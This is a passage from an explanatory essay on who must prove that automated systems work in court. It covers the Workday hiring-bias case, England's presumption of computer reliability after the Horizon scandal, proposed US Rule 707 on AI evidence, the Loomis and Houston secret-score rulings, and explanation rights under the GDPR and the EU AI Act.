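The claimants tried again. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin ruled on 22 June that Californian discrimination law could cover people who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state. She also let the disability claim continue. It alleges that hiring software can use proxies for illness, such as employment gaps that look like medical leave. She struck out a new race claim and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer, because the claimants had added them without permission. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against the age ruling, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026).

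No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. To win their age claim, the claimants will have to identify the practice, show that people over 40 are at a significant disadvantage, and show that the practice causes it. If they succeed, Workday can still try to prove that the practice rests on a reasonable factor other than age.

### Getting the records

In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents whose value is proportionate to the cost of producing them. When federal judges decide what is proportionate, they consider factors including how much money is at stake and which side already has access to the information. The last factor helps Ana, because the bank has nearly all the information.

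Signs of error help at this stage because they make a request specific. A demand for everything about the bank's model is easy to refuse as excessive. If Ana has found that Beth was approved with a nearly identical file, she can ask for both scores, the cut-off and the version of the program used on each date. A conflict of interest can also help. Since *Glenn*, many American courts have let people refused disability benefits request limited records of how the insurer handled its conflict. A judge can also order disclosure without deciding that anything went wrong, as happened with TrueAllele's code in New Jersey.

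In English criminal courts, by contrast, prosecutors must hand over any material that might reasonably weaken their case or help the defence, whether or not the defendant asks. A defendant who thinks the prosecution has withheld something can apply for it, but needs reasonable cause to believe that it exists. A postmaster who knew only that the money didn't add up would struggle to identify the bug report that explained why. Disclosure therefore depends heavily on the prosecutor's honesty and curiosity.

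### England's presumption that the computer worked

Until 2000, the law in England and Wales put the initial burden on the party using the computer's output. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred a computer-produced document as evidence of the facts in it unless that party showed that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the document.

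The rule was less demanding than it sounds. In *R v Shephard*, a shoplifting case from the early 1990s, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that the tills had been working. She did not have to be a computer expert. But the rule could also lead to disputes about irrelevant faults. In 1997, the House of Lords considered a breath-testing machine with an inaccurate clock and held that the clock had no bearing on the alcohol reading.

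The same year, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without a replacement. According to Mason's *Evidence from computers*, it thought the section served "no useful purpose". Courts already presumed that mechanical instruments such as clocks had been working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the Commission expected them to extend this to computers. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the presumption replaced it the following year. The Post Office had argued for the change in its response to the Commission's consultation, according to Solicitors Journal.

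The Commission's reasoning depended on the belief that operators can see most computer errors, or cause them by typing something wrong. That is roughly true of a jammed till, but it describes Horizon poorly, because a bug there could change a branch's balance without any sign on the screen. Mason gives a smaller example from James Christie, a software specialist who bought a fish supper in Girvan, Scotland, and later found that his bank statement put the purchase in Lynmouth, Devon, about 450 miles away. Neither he nor the café could have seen the mistake when he paid.

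The presumption can be rebutted. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) states that if a defendant shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the prosecution must prove that it was. In theory, then, the defendant has only a burden of production. Mason argues that in practice the repeal reversed the burden of proof, because defendants had to explain why a court should not believe the output.

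The presumption is also narrower than people may assume. A computer can work exactly as its programmers intended and still produce a wrong decision. Robodebt's software, for example, calculated its averages correctly. A court that presumes a computer worked correctly has no reason to presume that the inputs were true or that the rule was lawful. English criminal law has a separate requirement for inputs. Under section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, if a statement produced by a machine depends on information that a person supplied, the party using the statement must prove that the information was accurate. The section does not change the presumption about the machine itself.

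### Attempts to change the presumption

In January 2025 the ministry asked for views on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's balances or the output of fraud-detection software, but not material that a device merely records. The rules would stay the same for texts, emails, photographs, the contents of a phone and breathalyser readings. Breathalysers fit awkwardly in this group because they measure alcohol rather than just recording something, but courts deal with a great many readings and the government approves the machines in advance.

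Some replies called for much more than a change to the presumption. *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025), written for a research project on uncertain technologies in criminal justice, argued that developers and prosecutors should have to establish that a system is reliable, and that prosecutors should treat its known errors as evidence that may help the defence. CILEX, the legal executives' professional body, stressed the need for experts and signed statements of truth in *Use of evidence generated by software* (2025). It predicted that without the presumption, courts and lawyers would soon settle on standard evidence for showing that a system was sound, which would limit the extra work.

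The main argument against requiring prosecutors to prove that every device worked is that cases could take longer. The Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports this warning from the ministry. Another argument is that the presumption was not the real cause of the Horizon convictions. DIGIT reports that the government, when it opened the call for evidence, blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. Many postmasters could have rebutted the presumption if the Post Office had handed over its bug reports.

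That is probably right about many of the cases, but it doesn't show that the presumption was harmless. The presumption relieves prosecutors of having to prove that a system works, which would require them to look for its faults. They may therefore never ask the supplier about faults, and then they have nothing to disclose.

Opposition and backbench peers tried to change the law in 2026 through a bill on victims and courts. In February, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing back section 69 (House of Lords, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). JUSTICE, a law-reform charity that briefed Parliament on the proposal, said in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) that AI and faked recordings made the change more urgent. Also in February, another minister, Lord Stockwood, said work was under way to bring the matter to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints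 at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

In March, Chakrabarti proposed a more flexible version. It would have abolished the presumption but allowed computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This would have dealt with the breath-test clock, since a judge could dismiss a pointless challenge without hearing an expert. The Conservative spokesman, Lord Keen, told the House of Lords that the case for removing the presumption was now clear, and complained that ministers had had almost a year since the call for evidence closed.

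Lord Arbuthnot, a longstanding campaigner for the postmasters, told the House of Lords that France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to pass formal tests. He was citing a letter comparing other countries that the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, had sent to peers. He said criminal trials in those countries had not stopped. After meeting Levitt, he had the impression that she wanted to act through the rules of criminal procedure instead of legislation. Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment.

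The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, had a related item on its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) about evidence from computers and rules to encourage compliance with "existing statutory conditions for admissibility". Such rules could make prosecutors prove their inputs more carefully, but enforcing existing conditions is a smaller change than abolishing the presumption, which the withdrawn amendment would have done. The Starmer government, which issued the call for evidence, has since ended, so any decision to go further now rests with its successor.

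### Machine evidence in American courts

In American federal courts, which have no single rule like England's, a party who wants to use a computer's output must first authenticate it by offering enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party says it is. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9), the party can do this by describing the system and showing that it produces an accurate result. A genuine printout can still record a mistaken calculation, and *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses criticism that the rule's wording confuses whether a document is genuine with whether it is right.

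Human experts face a stricter test. Under Rule 702, the party calling an expert must show that it is more likely than not that the expert's opinion will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, and applies reliable methods reliably to the case. If the expert used software to reach that opinion, the judge can examine the software too. But if a police officer runs a photograph through a face-recognition program and tells the jury the result, it isn't clear that Rule 702 applies, because the officer isn't an expert and offers no opinion of his own.

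Proposed Rule 707 would extend the four requirements of Rule 702 to machine output that a party offers without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a group of judges and lawyers, published the proposal for comment in August 2025. Its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) reports more than 70 written responses.

Respondents disagreed about whether the proposal addressed an existing problem. Williams (2026) reports in *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* that the Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar said that parties were already using such evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others objected that the term "machine-generated" could cover the output of almost any device with a computer chip.

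The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026. The new text, given in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), covers only artificial intelligence and requires advance notice to the other side. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

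The draft rule's explanatory note tells judges to ask, much as an investigator would, whether the training data represent the people in the case, what records the system keeps, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether people independent of the developer have tested the system. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the evidence unless an expert can show how the system was trained and that its error rate is low.

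None of this is law. The committee decided not to publish the new draft yet and planned to consult technical experts about it at its autumn meeting. The body that oversees the committee agreed in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

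The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, which are recordings or images fabricated with AI, and is holding it in reserve. Anyone who called a recording fake would first have to offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If they did, the other side would have to show that the recording was more likely genuine than not. The initial burden of production is reasonable for deepfakes because the person in a fake video often has evidence, such as proof that she was somewhere else. It would be much harsher for someone disputing a secret score, who may have nothing except the score.

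Many automated decisions would also fall outside Rule 707. It governs evidence at a federal trial, but a benefits agency doesn't need a court's permission to use a program, and the federal evidence rules don't apply at sentencing, where risk scores have had some of their greatest influence.

### Two courts and two secret scores

In 2013 police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report prepared for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, which rated him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

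The company that owned COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis couldn't find out how the tool had weighed the facts about him. He argued that this violated due process, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Most of the inputs came from public records or his own answers, so he could check those even though he couldn't check the calculation. The sentencing judge had also given other reasons for the sentence and said he would have imposed the same one without the scores.

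The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and from treating them as decisive. Any report that includes the scores must include a warning to the judge that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that some studies have raised concerns about how COMPAS classifies minority offenders, and that nobody had yet validated COMPAS for Wisconsin's population.

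It is hard to know what a judge should do with these warnings, which give a reason to distrust the score but don't show whether Loomis's was too high, too low or about right. Checking the inputs can catch a false entry but not a faulty weight or a mistake in the arithmetic.

A year later, a federal judge in Texas took a different view of a secret score. Houston's school district rated teachers with a program, owned by the software company SAS, that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The district wanted to remove most of the teachers with the lowest ratings. SAS kept its method secret, and the district did not check the scores itself. Even the teachers' expert, who had more access than any teacher, couldn't reproduce them.

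In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston ISD* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith held that the teachers could take their due process claim to trial because they had a legal interest in keeping their jobs and no meaningful way to check that the district had calculated their scores correctly. He rejected their other constitutional claims, including an argument that the ratings were irrational, because a crude measure can still have a rational connection to better teaching.

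The judge didn't order SAS to reveal its code. He said that if a public body bases important decisions on a method too secret to allow a fair hearing, the remedy is to stop the body from using it that way, and the company can keep its secret. The case settled that October, before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers couldn't verify.

Neither court required proof that the score was wrong, but they disagreed about how much checking a fair process requires. The Wisconsin judges were satisfied that Loomis could check most of the inputs, while Smith thought the teachers needed to be able to check the result as well. Part of the difference is explained by the role of the score, which was one factor among several in Loomis's sentence but could be enough to end a teacher's career. It explains only part because Loomis had more to lose. *Houston* is also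 the weaker precedent, because it is a trial judge's ruling that the claim could go forward, while *Loomis* is a final decision of a state's highest court.

In *Houston*, the teachers could bring a claim without evidence of error because their complaint was that they couldn't check for errors. They could show this without seeing the code. In Idaho, the participants in *K.W. v. Armstrong* won without proving that each budget was wrong. But these claims depend on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which binds public bodies, so Ana can't make one against a private bank.

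### European rights that need no suspicion

In the European Union, Ana could ask the bank for an explanation without alleging a mistake. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation what data it holds about them. If the organisation makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone, Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

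The Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the case of the woman refused a €10-a-month phone contract. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither the bare algorithm nor a detailed account of every step is acceptable. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result may be acceptable. She should be able to check that the data are accurate and that the result is consistent with them. In her case, the result didn't appear to be consistent with the data.

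The credit agency said that a fuller explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court held that a company can't settle the matter just by claiming this. The company must give the allegedly secret information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the affected person may see. Because an independent body examines the information first, she doesn't have to argue about a document whose contents she can only guess. A country's law also can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved, as an Austrian provision generally did.

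The right applies only when a decision is fully automated, so an operator may try to avoid it by having a clerk approve each result. The Court made this harder in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, holding that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A score may still fall outside the right if a clerk really does weigh it against other evidence. Enforcing the right can also take years. An Austrian court had told the credit agency to explain itself in 2019, and the woman was still trying to make it comply when the case reached the Court in Luxembourg.

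The GDPR gives people the right to have a person review a fully automated decision and to contest it. An explanation doesn't overturn the decision, but people may need one as evidence that the decision was wrong.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that a human takes part in making. It applies when an operator relies on the output of a listed high-risk system, such as one for credit or public benefits, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the operator for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, without having to show that anything went wrong. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already give her such a right, and other laws can restrict it.

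It is unclear when Article 86 of the EU AI Act starts to apply. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and it is in a different chapter from the high-risk duties that lawmakers postponed, so a lawyer could argue that it already applies. But it depends on the rules that define a high-risk system, and for the listed uses those rules start on 2 December 2027. That is the safer date for anyone planning to rely on Article 86.

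| Regime | What triggers it | Who must show what | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| US discrimination claim | Plausible allegation of unequal results | Claimant proves the disparity and its cause, then the defence must justify the practice | Damages or a change of practice |
| US due process claim | A public body takes away a job, benefit or liberty | Claimant shows that she had no fair way to check the decision | A new procedure, or an end to the score's use |
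| English criminal trial | Evidence that the software may have failed | Defence offers that evidence, then the prosecution proves that it worked | Exclusion of the evidence or acquittal |
| Proposed US Rule 707 (not in force) | A party offers AI output without an expert | That party shows that the output is reliable | Exclusion of the evidence |
| GDPR | A significant, fully automated decision | Operator explains it and justifies any secrecy | An explanation and human review |
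| AI Act, Article 86 | A harmful decision that relies on a listed system | Operator explains the system's role | An explanation |

### Who should have to prove that a system works

The best argument for presuming that computers work is that they usually do. Almost every modern trial includes some computer output, from phone records to the time on a receipt. If prosecutors needed an engineer to vouch for each one, trials would take longer and cost more, and a guilty driver could avoid conviction because nobody had serviced a clock. People would also raise doubts they didn't believe in, since a challenge takes little effort and might make the other side give up.

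This argument is good when the evidence is a receipt, but weaker when one system's output is nearly the whole case against someone. The Horizon cases showed that a system that is usually right can still be wrong about the figure in dispute.

The cost argument also tends to count the same work many times, because an owner doesn't have to test its software afresh for every defendant. If an independent examination of Horizon had cost £1 million, it would have come to about £1,000 for each of the roughly 1,000 people convicted. It also makes sense for the side that can find a fault much more easily to look for it. The Post Office and Fujitsu could have done the work far more cheaply than any postmaster because they had the logs and the engineers.

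Moving the burden of proof to the system's owner isn't enough if the owner can meet it with a standard statement. At the 2019 Horizon trial, a Fujitsu employee said in a witness statement that the system had been operating properly at all material times, or that any fault had not affected the records. This was close to the wording of section 69, which Parliament had repealed nearly 20 years before. Fraser found that it was a standard paragraph Fujitsu had also used in 2010. Bringing back section 69 alone might therefore lead owners to submit many more paragraphs like this.

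In 2020 a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including Mason and the barrister Paul Marshall, recommended to the Ministry of Justice that the party relying on a system first hand over documents that any well-run system should already have, such as the log of known errors, records of changes and audit results. If these showed nothing relevant, the case could continue much as it does now. If they raised a real doubt, the system's owner would have to prove that the fault had not affected the disputed output.

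This deals with the central difficulty because the defendant gets the log before having to say what is in it. It also lets judges dismiss trivial challenges, since someone who has seen the log and still can't point to a relevant fault has a weaker claim to more time and money. Courts could keep the presumption for everyday devices that an independent body has already tested.

The log would be less useful for challenging a machine-learning model, whose mistakes often aren't bugs. If a lender's model underrates women with thin credit files, that wouldn't appear in a log of software faults. The equivalent documents would be the model's error rates for different groups, the results of retraining, and the records of what data it received about Ana. An owner might also keep fewer records so that it had less to hand over. A court could discourage this by refusing to presume that a system worked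 if its owner had kept no record of its failures.
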